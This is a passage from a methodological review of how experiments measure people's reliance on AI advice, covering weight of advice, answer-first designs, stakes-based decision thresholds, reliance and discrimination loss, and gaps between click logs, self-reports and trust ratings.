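The share of cases lost depends on the task. In the medical experiment, the no-AI group matched the AI on 58.4% of answers. If first answers had matched the AI about as often, RAIR and RSR would have excluded more than half of the data. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used five-option questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and had to drop only 12.9% of cases.

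### Measuring partial movement

When the answer is a number, people can accept part of the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees an AI's estimate of 800 and settles on 700, the weight of advice is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) used house prices to study how people respond when an AI's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge or from variability in prices. They point out that a buyer's existing belief about a property can anchor the final estimate. A low weight of advice may therefore reflect a strong prior belief as well as a response to the uncertainty the AI expressed.

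The formula is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. One participant in the study by Bo and colleagues guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded weights with a magnitude above 5. Some papers, including the one by Campagner and colleagues, print the formula with absolute values, so a person who starts at 600, sees advice of 700 and moves away to 500 scores 1, the same as a person who adopts the advice in full.

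The average weight of advice can also mislead. Bo and colleagues found that weights tended to cluster at two points because many people either took the advice or ignored it, so an average of 0.5 could describe a group in which hardly anyone moved halfway. The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether a change brought the estimate closer to the truth.

### A test of disclaimers and highlighting

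Bo and colleagues used first answers to compare ways of discouraging overreliance on a language model. They recruited 400 online participants, 397 of whom passed the attention checks, and gave each one two difficult LSAT reasoning questions and two photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered, read advice generated with GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers assigned good or bad advice at random, so question difficulty could not explain why people followed good advice more often.

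The study had four groups. The control group saw an answer with a short explanation. The disclaimer group saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify it. In the highlighting group, words the model had given a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink. Participants knew that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen the words. The last group read an argument for the answer without the answer itself.

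The table below shows the LSAT results. The ratio in the bottom row is the adoption rate for helpful advice divided by the rate for unhelpful advice, so 1 means that people did not distinguish between the two.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice adopted (RAIR) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unhelpful advice rejected (RSR) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
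| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting helped people resist unhelpful advice (p = 0.01). It may also have made them less likely to follow helpful advice, but that drop was not significant (p = 0.1). The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because the paper makes 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for multiple testing, and the improvement did not appear in the bean-counting task. No group's final accuracy on the LSAT questions differed significantly from the control group's.

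Bo and colleagues' RSR figures are not comparable with those of Schemmer and colleagues. With five options, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another, and Bo and colleagues count this as overreliance. Participants got only 36.0% of their first answers right, so in many of the cases behind these RSR figures the first answer was already wrong.

In the bean-counting task, the result for highlighting depended on how much movement counted as reliance. If any movement towards the advice counted, people relied on helpful advice 91% of the time in the control group and 93% of the time with highlighting. If only near-complete adoption counted, the figures were 47% and 30%, a significant drop (p = 0.02). With highlighting, people still used the advice but were less willing to adopt it in full. An experiment that recorded only whether people accepted or rejected an answer would not have shown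 this.

### Does answering first change what people do?

Bo and colleagues accept that asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they take advice. They defend it as a fair imitation of a student who attempts a problem before checking with a chatbot. They also argue that paid participants otherwise have little reason to engage with a question, so showing the advice immediately would produce artificially high overreliance.

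Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two procedures. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's predictions alongside the X-ray. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the predictions and could then revise it. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing that the AI disagreed. They also considered the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

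A plausible explanation is that the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first felt committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find decisions hard to reverse and regret reversals more, even when the outcome improves. But the difference could also arise if seeing the predictions at the start made the other group look less carefully for themselves. The experiment cannot show which group behaved more naturally. The effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, so it may matter less when mistakes are serious, but that conclusion is tentative because the study had only 19 participants.

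Other comparisons point mostly the same way. According to Fogliato and colleagues, when people answered first, Buçinca and co-authors found less reliance on wrong advice, Green and Chen found slightly better predictions, and an earlier study by Fogliato found no difference. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that experts who answer first are less likely to use an AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which delaying the advice and showing it only selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded right advice more often. The delay may not explain all of the effect, because the advice was also selective.

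Reliance may therefore start lower in a sequential experiment than when the AI answers at once, leaving a hedge less room to reduce it. These comparisons varied the timing of the advice, not the hedging, so they don't show how much this distorts the hedge's measured effect. Comparing two groups that both answer first can still be a fair test of a hedge under that procedure, but the effect may not be the same size for people who read the AI's answer first.

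Asking for a second answer can also cause people to switch. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants could earn a bonus for each of their two answers. Bo and colleagues note that some may have given different answers to improve their chances of winning at least one bonus. These participants would appear to rely on the AI when they were only hedging. Participants in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment with personal finance questions, were told that they could update or keep their choice after seeing the AI's response. In ordinary life, people who have just answered a question are seldom invited to answer it again.

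The objection that recording a first answer takes extra effort is less certain. Fogliato and colleagues expected the two-step procedure to take longer, but the radiologists spent about the same time on it. However, they were experts doing a familiar task and would have had to examine each X-ray anyway, whereas participants in the medical experiment would have needed to search the web before giving a first answer.

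The mismatch with ordinary chatbot use is harder to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that people can make their own prediction in every case and consult the AI before deciding. This assumption fits a radiologist better than someone who could only guess. Some requests, such as asking for a draft of a letter, have no first answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's output can be partly correct, which doesn't fit a scheme of eight combinations of right and wrong.

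Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, also see a gap between experiments that ask for an independent decision first and the way people use AI in practice. They instead use a statistical model to infer how much people rely on an AI when its advice is visible from the start, with answers given without the AI as a comparison. This means nobody has to commit to a first answer. However, the model can only estimate individual changes of mind, and those estimates are only as good as its assumptions about what people would have answered alone.

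## How can reliance be judged when correctness is not known in advance?

Most measures of reliance compare a person's decision with the correct answer, which the person did not know when deciding. All three views of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis describe make this comparison. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on different displays of an AI's uncertainty, uses the same comparison and counts agreement with the AI as overreliance whenever the AI was wrong.

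*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "outcome-graded reliance" for reliance judged by whether the AI turned out to be correct, and shows the problem with it using bank loans. Suppose two people submit identical applications and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Under outcome grading, the loan officer was right to follow the AI for the applicant who repaid and wrong to follow it for the one who defaulted, although the officer could not have told them apart from their applications.

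Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which judges a decision by what the person could expect beforehand. On this view, people rely appropriately if they follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, and not otherwise. For example, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

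### When is relying worth the risk?

The decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that relying on an answer gains g if the answer is right and loses l if it is wrong, while declining it gains and loses nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, the average result of relying is:

pg − (1 − p)l

This is positive when p(g + l) is greater than l, so the person should rely when:

p > l ÷ (g + l)

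In the earlier example, 60 of 100 hedged answers were right. If relying on a right answer gains one point and relying on a wrong one loses one, the threshold for relying is 50%. Relying on all 100 answers gains 60 points and loses 40, for a net gain of 20. If the person has only the hedge to go on, no other policy does better on average. Outcome grading still counts 40 of the 100 decisions as overreliance.

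Larger losses reverse the advice, as the table shows.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold for relying | Result of relying on all 100 | Best policy | How outcome grading scores the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +20 | Rely on all | 40 cases of overreliance |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | Decline all | 60 cases of underreliance |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | Decline all | 60 cases of underreliance |

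The best policy changes when the loss from a wrong answer is one and a half times the gain from a right one. The hedge and the AI's accuracy are the same in every row, so whether a person should accept these answers depends on the stakes.

Doctors have reasoned in this way since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar rule for testing language models. If the instructions set a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more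 than 90% confident.

The threshold applies only if the person can decline. Many experiments require a yes or a no, so someone who rejects the AI's answer must give their own and risk the same penalty. If they would be right with probability q, relying is better when p is greater than q, whatever g and l are. Raising the penalty for all mistakes in such an experiment may make participants more careful, but it does not change which answer they should give. To test whether people take the stakes into account, an experiment therefore has to let them decline, as the trivia game in *REL-A.I.* did.

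### When is checking worth the cost?

People can often check an answer before deciding whether to rely on it. Suppose a check always shows whether the answer is right but reduces the result by c. The person then relies on right answers and declines wrong ones, so the average result is pg − c. Checking is better than relying without checking when c is less than (1 − p)l, the average loss it prevents. It is better than declining without checking when c is less than pg, the average gain it makes possible.

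For example, suppose relying on a right answer gains ten points, relying on a wrong one loses ten, and checking first deducts two. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, relying earns two points on average, checking earns four and declining earns nothing. Checking is best when the chance is between 20% and 80%. Above that range the person should rely on the answer without checking, and below it they should discard the answer. If checking deducted more than five points, it would never be worthwhile. Medicine has the same three zones. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a lower threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test.

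With these payoffs, a hedge that lowers someone's estimate from 90% to 60% should lead them to check the answer rather than reject it. If the check confirms the answer, they will accept it just as they would have without the hedge, so the agreement rate would not reflect the benefit.

Real checks can also be wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act on stored information, proves that an imperfect check is useful only within a limited range of stakes. Whatever the check shows, the agent should act if a mistake would do little harm and hold back if it would do a great deal. Suppose a check is right 90% of the time. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has a 93% chance after passing it. That is still too low to act on if the harm from a mistake is more than 13.5 times the benefit of a right answer, so the check would be a waste of effort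 because the agent should hold back either way.

Skipping a check can be sensible even when it makes a person less accurate. Suppose someone has no idea of the answer to a yes-or-no question and faces the ten-point stakes and two-point check described above. Without an AI, they should check, which makes them right every time and earns eight points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, relying on it without checking earns nine points on average. The AI leaves them better off, but an experiment that measured only accuracy would record a fall from 100% to 95%.

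In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this kind of trade-off mathematically. A person who knows how reliable the advice is receives it, then chooses how much to investigate. Chen, Lin and Huang judge the final decision without counting the cost of investigating. They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible states of the world and the cost of investigating depends in a particular way on how much uncertainty it removes. With three possible states, advice can do harm by stopping a useful investigation. The proof does not cover the example above, even though it has only two states, because the check costs the same however sure the person already is.

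This makes it harder to interpret the lower accuracy of people who saw unhedged replies in the medical experiment. Accuracy alone cannot show whether they trusted the AI too readily or had reasonable expectations of it and decided that a search was not worth the effort.

### Two ways to lose points

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, turns this reasoning into a measure. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases like this one.

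In the earlier example of 100 two-option questions, the person and the AI disagreed on 40, and the person switched to the AI's answer on 21 of those. Suppose the AI hedged on 16 of the 40 disagreements and was right on five of those 16. It did not hedge on the other 24 and was right on 20 of them.

| Quantity | How to find it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever is better overall, here the AI | 70 |
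| Rational benchmark | Follow the AI on the 24 unhedged disagreements and the person on the 16 hedged ones | 76 |
| Benchmark at the person's own rate of reliance | Follow the AI on only 21 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 74 |
| Actual performance | What the person did | 69 |

The person fell seven answers short of the benchmark. Two are reliance loss, because the person followed the AI in 21 disagreements when the ideal number was 24. The other five are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The framework divides each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, six answers here, so the scores are 0.33 and 0.83. They add up to more than 1 because the person did worse than someone who always followed the AI.

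The person's choice turned out to be wrong in 16 of the 40 disagreements. With the information available, the ideal decision-maker would still have been wrong in nine, so the person could have avoided only seven mistakes.

The framework counts losses in points because the wrong rate of reliance sometimes lowers the score only slightly. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every rate does equally well.

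Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers had not improved results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused overreliance, because people did better with them when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. A hedge that made people more cautious about every answer would therefore have helped very little, while one that marked the doubtful answers could have helped a lot.

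The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the pattern in the collected data in advance. When every question is a different text, this comes close to knowing the answers, which brings back the hindsight the framework was meant to remove. Guo and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and discrimination loss was still the main problem.

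The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of answering its question. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better at the task than the participants that always following it did almost as well as the benchmark, so even perfect judgement about when to overrule the AI would have gained them very little.

The third dataset comes from Fogliato's earlier study, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Answering first made no clear difference to accuracy in that study. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them recognise the AI's mistakes.

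Later work measures how much useful information people leave unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have drawn from all the available information, while people's judgements without the AI captured about 15%. People who had the AI's help captured only about 30%, so they left much of the useful information in its predictions unused.

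*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that how much an AI can add depends on the joint value of what the person and the AI know, not on the AI's accuracy alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea by having 421 people estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, and the other used only features that people could understand. The first reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the researchers had designed the task to produce it.

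### What participants need to be told

Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker is fair only if they had the information the ideal decision-maker would need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that participants must know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true and how the researchers will score each choice. They also need enough information to work out how likely each possibility is.

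One of their examples is a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Guo, Wu and colleagues use the same decision, and deduct 50 points for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 100 for getting wet. With these payoffs, a person should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Someone who takes one at 40% has chosen well, even if the day stays dry. If participants don't know the payoffs, they can't work out the threshold, and the researchers have no grounds for calling either choice a mistake.

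Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and their framework applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition. Only seven consistently scored answers by the rule they had used to reward participants.

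To judge reliance in an experiment on hedging, researchers would need participants to know how often hedged and unhedged replies are right, and what they lose by making a mistake. If participants know that hedged replies are right 60% of the time, that gains and losses are equal and that they cannot check the replies, a participant who rejects every hedged reply has underrelied. Without this information, the same participant may have reasonably guessed that hedged replies are usually wrong.

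A well-defined problem also helps researchers work out why people fell short. Hullman and colleagues separate four sources of loss, and each has a counterpart in hedging. People may start with the wrong idea of how accurate the AI is, misread the hedge, read it correctly but change their estimate by too much or too little, or reach a sound estimate but make a choice that does not fit it. Clearer wording would help with a misread hedge but not with a poor choice.

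Randomised experiments that do not meet the standard can still show that a hedge raised accuracy. Hullman and colleagues object only to the further claim that participants decided badly.

### Unknown stakes, unknown odds and no right answer

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what a user stands to gain or lose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Even in medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold for treatment, which varies with the patient's condition and the weight that doctors and patients give each risk.

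Researchers can ask people about their stakes. Hullman and colleagues suggest finding out what people value in an exploratory study, then giving those values to participants in the main experiment. Researchers can also repeat the analysis for many payoffs, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does for explanations of AI predictions. If one explanation is more informative under every payoff tested, the user's exact payoff does not matter. Often no option will be best under all of them, but researchers can still report where the advice changes. For the 60% hedge, relying on the answer is worthwhile for anyone who would lose less than 1.5 times what they stand to gain, and readers can judge whether that applies to them.

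Reliance is harder to judge when a question has no agreed right answer, such as whether to change career. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method requires a true state of the world against which to score a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance on advice about such questions by its results, so that overreliance means relying on the AI and not achieving the desired outcome. This widens the range of questions researchers can study, but it again grades decisions by their outcomes, so a person who took sensible career advice and then lost the new job in a recession would count as having overrelied.

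Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, try to assess a model's advice before anyone acts on it. They ask the model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it, add details and move it to related situations. A recommendation that changes when they only repeat or reword the question gets the lowest of four ratings, and one that passes every test gets the highest. In their main set of 100 questions, higher ratings were associated with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models tested, and the association was statistically significant for six. The method can identify advice that has almost no basis, but it can't show that stable advice is good, because a model may repeat the same mistake however the question is worded, and people may make that mistake too.

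The last objection is that the ideal decision-maker knows how often hedged replies are right, whereas most chatbot users have never seen such a record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information a person has when deciding. Hullman and colleagues reply that the benchmark is a standard for comparison and does not assume that people are rational. Their reply defends using the benchmark to measure room for improvement well, but it does not justify blaming users for falling short.

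Suppose a user gains one point for relying on a right answer and loses three for relying on a wrong one, so relying is worthwhile only if answers are right more than 75% of the time. The user believes that hedged replies are right 80% of the time and reasonably relies on them, but the true figure is 60%, so the user loses an average of 60 points per 100 answers. The benchmark correctly shows a loss, but to learn whether a mistaken belief caused it, researchers also have to ask participants how often they expect hedged replies to be right. They could prevent the mistaken belief by telling participants the true figure at the start, but those participants would then know something that most users of real assistants do not.

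## Do decisions, clicks and self-reports tell the same story?

Besides a person's final answer, experimenters can record whether the person opens a link or searches the web and how long they take to decide. They can also ask how confident the person feels and how much they trust the AI. Researchers treat all of these as signs of reliance, but changing how an AI expresses doubt often affects one and not the others.

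### Three displays of uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They recruited 275 people online and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, leaving 192, with 48 in each of four groups. Participants answered the eight yes-or-no questions from Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, and the AI was again right on four.

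Every group read the same replies, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given them a lower probability. All participants could open links to sources or use a Google search panel on the same screen, and the researchers logged both.

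An asterisk in the table marks a significant difference from the group with no display.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Reported using the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
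| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

The word-level display raised agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Participants who saw the display did not report using the AI's answer more often.

The step-level display left agreement unchanged, but more participants said they had used the AI's answer. Participants who saw this display also clicked fewer links and searched the web less than those with no display. A researcher who recorded only final answers would conclude that the word-level display increased reliance and the step-level display had no effect, while one who recorded only self-reports would conclude the opposite.

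The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the main comparison, participants clicked links on 55.7% of questions with no display and 31.8% with the step-level display. But a later passage gives the step-level group's rate as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average 31.8%. The paper's table gives 20.2% and 36.6% for these cases. One of the paper's margins of error for clicks also extends to 103.3%, but a share of questions cannot exceed 100%.

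The most likely explanation is that some of these figures are clicks per 100 questions, while others are the share of questions with at least one click. If so, people clicked about 56 links per 100 questions with no display and 32 with the step-level display. Both sets of figures that allow a comparison show fewer clicks with the step-level display, so the drop is more certain than its size. Web searches fell from 34.2 to 24.7, probably also per 100 questions.

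### What people say they checked

Kim and colleagues also logged clicks on links and asked participants after each question what they had based their answer on. In the three groups that saw AI replies, participants clicked a link on 30.6% to 34.9% of questions, but reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources on 64.2% to 71.6% of questions.

The gap is even wider in the paper's main results, where the estimates are 2.7% to 7.2% for clicks and 74.7% to 85.5% for reported use. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to their statistical model, which allows for differences between participants. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, 50 of the 94 participants never clicked a link, while 17 clicked at least one for every question. The model estimates the rate for a typical participant, who hardly ever clicks, so its estimate is far below the group's average. This explains why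 the estimates are more extreme than the raw figures, but not why the raw figures differ by a factor of two.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the remaining gap. Participants may have overstated their use of the links, as people often do in self-reports. They may also have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant described accepting the AI's answer whenever a link's title seemed to confirm it. This is a quick and fairly weak check that a click log would not record.

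Other studies have found similarly low click rates. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) studied users of several chat assistants. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Counting only clicks would therefore have missed much of the attention people paid to references. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they reviewed sources more often than they asked for confidence scores, but they also said that opening sources could feel like too much effort.

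The choice of measure also affects whether a hedge seems to prompt checking. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, participants reported using the AI's answer for 73.2% of unhedged replies and 57.4% of hedged ones. They reported doing their own web search for 23.0% of unhedged replies and 34.1% of hedged ones. Both differences were significant, but clicks on links did not rise. Eleven people in the two hedge groups wrote that the AI's doubt had prompted them to use the links, but this may not be true of most participants.

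Nobody can check the reported rise in web searches, because the survey software could not record what participants did in other windows. The search panel in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* partly solves this problem by logging the searches made in it. Participants with no uncertainty display reported using a web search for about half of the questions, while the panel logged about 34 searches per 100 questions. Some participants may have exaggerated, and others may have searched in a separate tab. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may also have encouraged people to search by making the option visible.

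Logs are better for showing whether people took a particular action, and self-reports for showing what people think influenced them, but neither shows whether a source changed anyone's mind. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time, yet relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than the pages' content.

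### Trust, confidence and time

Two trust questionnaires can give different results even when the same people answer both. Kim and colleagues measured trusting beliefs with six statements, such as whether the AI was competent and honest, and trusting intentions with four, such as whether the participant would feel comfortable acting on its information. First-person hedges significantly lowered the intentions score, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but the beliefs score fell only from 3.90 to 3.86. Impersonal hedges did not significantly change either score.

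The small change in beliefs may be the average of two larger, opposite changes. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated the AI lower on both statements about competence (for example, 3.83 against 4.06), but slightly higher on both statements about honesty. An AI that admits doubt could plausibly seem both less competent and more honest. The researchers did not test the individual statements for significance, so this is only a possibility.

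People's ratings of their own understanding can be badly wrong. Participants who saw unhedged replies gave an average of 3.80 out of 5 to the statement that they understood when the AI's answers might be wrong, but they accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had planned to average this rating with one for a statement about what the AI's answers were based on. The two had an internal consistency of only 0.21 (0.8 is considered good), so the researchers advise reporting them separately.

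People may also follow an AI they rate poorly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five two-option questions with an AI and showed them the correct answer after each conversation. In one group, the AI argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of final questions.

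The final question was the one each student had felt least sure about, and people may follow an AI they think poorly of when their own answer is close to a guess. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently, and only 21% followed an AI with the same record. Even so, a student who expected the AI to be wrong again should have picked the other option, so good judgement doesn't easily explain the 61%.

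A trust questionnaire at the end of a session can reasonably show whether people would use a system again, but it is a poor measure of which answers they accepted. Asking about trust more often may help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance in earlier work, and proposes testing whether the trust they report after one decision predicts what they do in the next.

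Confidence ratings can reveal effects that barely show in people's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the whole-answer bar made people less sure of their own answers while leaving their agreement with the AI almost unchanged. But confidence ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw unhedged replies were about ten percentage points less accurate than people without the AI, but about equally confident (4.30 and 4.22).

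Confidence results can also depend on how the ratings are analyzed. In the main results of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, confidence in the AI's answers was lowest in the step-level group, at 3.44, compared with 3.58 with no display, but this difference was not significant. In a second analysis of the same ratings, confidence was highest in the step-level group, at 3.52, compared with 3.24 with no display. The researchers use the second analysis to suggest that the step-level display made people more confident in the AI, but the support is weak because the result reversed between the two analyses.

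Time on task can measure how much a hedge slows people down, but not how they spend the extra time. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, participants took 2.23 minutes over hedged replies and 1.84 over unhedged ones, a significant difference, yet their accuracy was almost the same. They may have thought harder without success, or spent the time puzzling over what the hedge meant. Times are harder to compare when participants see different screens. People without the AI took 1.57 minutes per question, against 2.13 for people who saw unhedged replies, but they had no reply to read and one fewer rating to give. Kim and colleagues point out that their time and source measures would have been more reliable in a laboratory, since an online timer keeps running while a participant does something else.

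### Is less checking a bad sign?

People may check less because they trust an AI too much, or because it has given them good reason to think a check isn't worthwhile. In the earlier example with ten-point stakes and a two-point check, checking was worthwhile only when the answer's chance of being right was between 20% and 80%. An informative uncertainty display would move some answers outside that range, and people should then check less. A display that only looks thorough could also reduce checking, but without giving people any reason to skip it.

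Some people skip checks deliberately. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of a mistake, and several did not check simple facts or matters of little importance to them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 12 people in the step-level group said they had not checked the AI's replies, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. Some of these 21 said they trusted the AI, and others said its replies seemed reliable and complete. Neither reason suggests that they used the percentages to decide which answers to check.

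Villavicencio, Pan and Wang suggest that people used the step-level diagram in place of outside sources. Whether this was a mistake depends partly on which checks they skipped, since a useful display should reduce checking mainly when the AI is right. The table below shows the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers, interpreted as clicks and searches per 100 questions.

| | No display | Reasoning steps |
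|---|---|---|
| Link clicks when the AI was right | 39.3 | 20.2 |
| Link clicks when the AI was wrong | 85.1 | 36.6 |
| Web searches when the AI was right | 26.5 | 14.8 |
| Web searches when the AI was wrong | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 47.2% | 50.6% |

People searched much less when the AI was right and about as much when it was wrong, which fits the favourable interpretation. Their clicks don't fit it, because they fell by about half whether the AI was right or wrong. The lost clicks may not have mattered much, since the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by only 3.4 percentage points. Some participants complained of broken or irrelevant links, so clicking may often have given them no useful information. But each group gave fewer than 200 answers to questions that the AI got wrong, which is too few to rule out a rise of ten points.

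The percentages were only a rough guide to which answers needed checking. The whole-answer bar showed 87% uncertainty for a wrong answer about when a drug gained approval and 7% for a right answer about shingles. But it showed 42% for the wrong answer about Ocella and 52% for a right answer about inflammation of the eye. The researchers had reviewed the three displays to remove obvious conflicts between them, so someone who relied on the step-level diagram probably had similarly mixed information.

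More checking does not guarantee better answers. One participant reported verifying the AI's replies carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. To learn whether checking helped, researchers need to record what people found, or at least compare accuracy with and without a check. That comparison is hard to interpret when people choose what to check, because they may choose the hardest questions.

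Another option is to make checking one of the possible answers. Warren and colleagues first asked people to judge whether a claim was true, with an AI's verdict and the evidence on the same screen. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers had the 208 participants in the main experiment choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Participants could open the evidence within the task by clicking. They overwhelmingly rated it as the most useful information, and those who reported less trust in the AI tended to rely more on the evidence. This design shows more directly when people want to check, but easy access to evidence probably makes checking more common than it would be in ordinary use. Records of real chats have a different weakness. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users write next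 but not what they believe or later decide.

### Choosing among many outcomes

Recording several measures shows more about how participants respond, but it also increases the chance of finding a significant result by luck. By convention, a difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a hedge had no effect and a researcher tested ten independent measures, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

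*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compares each of three displays with no display on ten measures per question, which makes 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 significant differences, and the paper reports six, so it is unlikely that all six are flukes, though one or two could be. This estimate is rough because the measures are related to each other. The researchers call these analyses confirmatory, but they mention no preregistration and no correction for the number of measures. They do report the measures that showed no effect, which lets readers make this kind of estimate.

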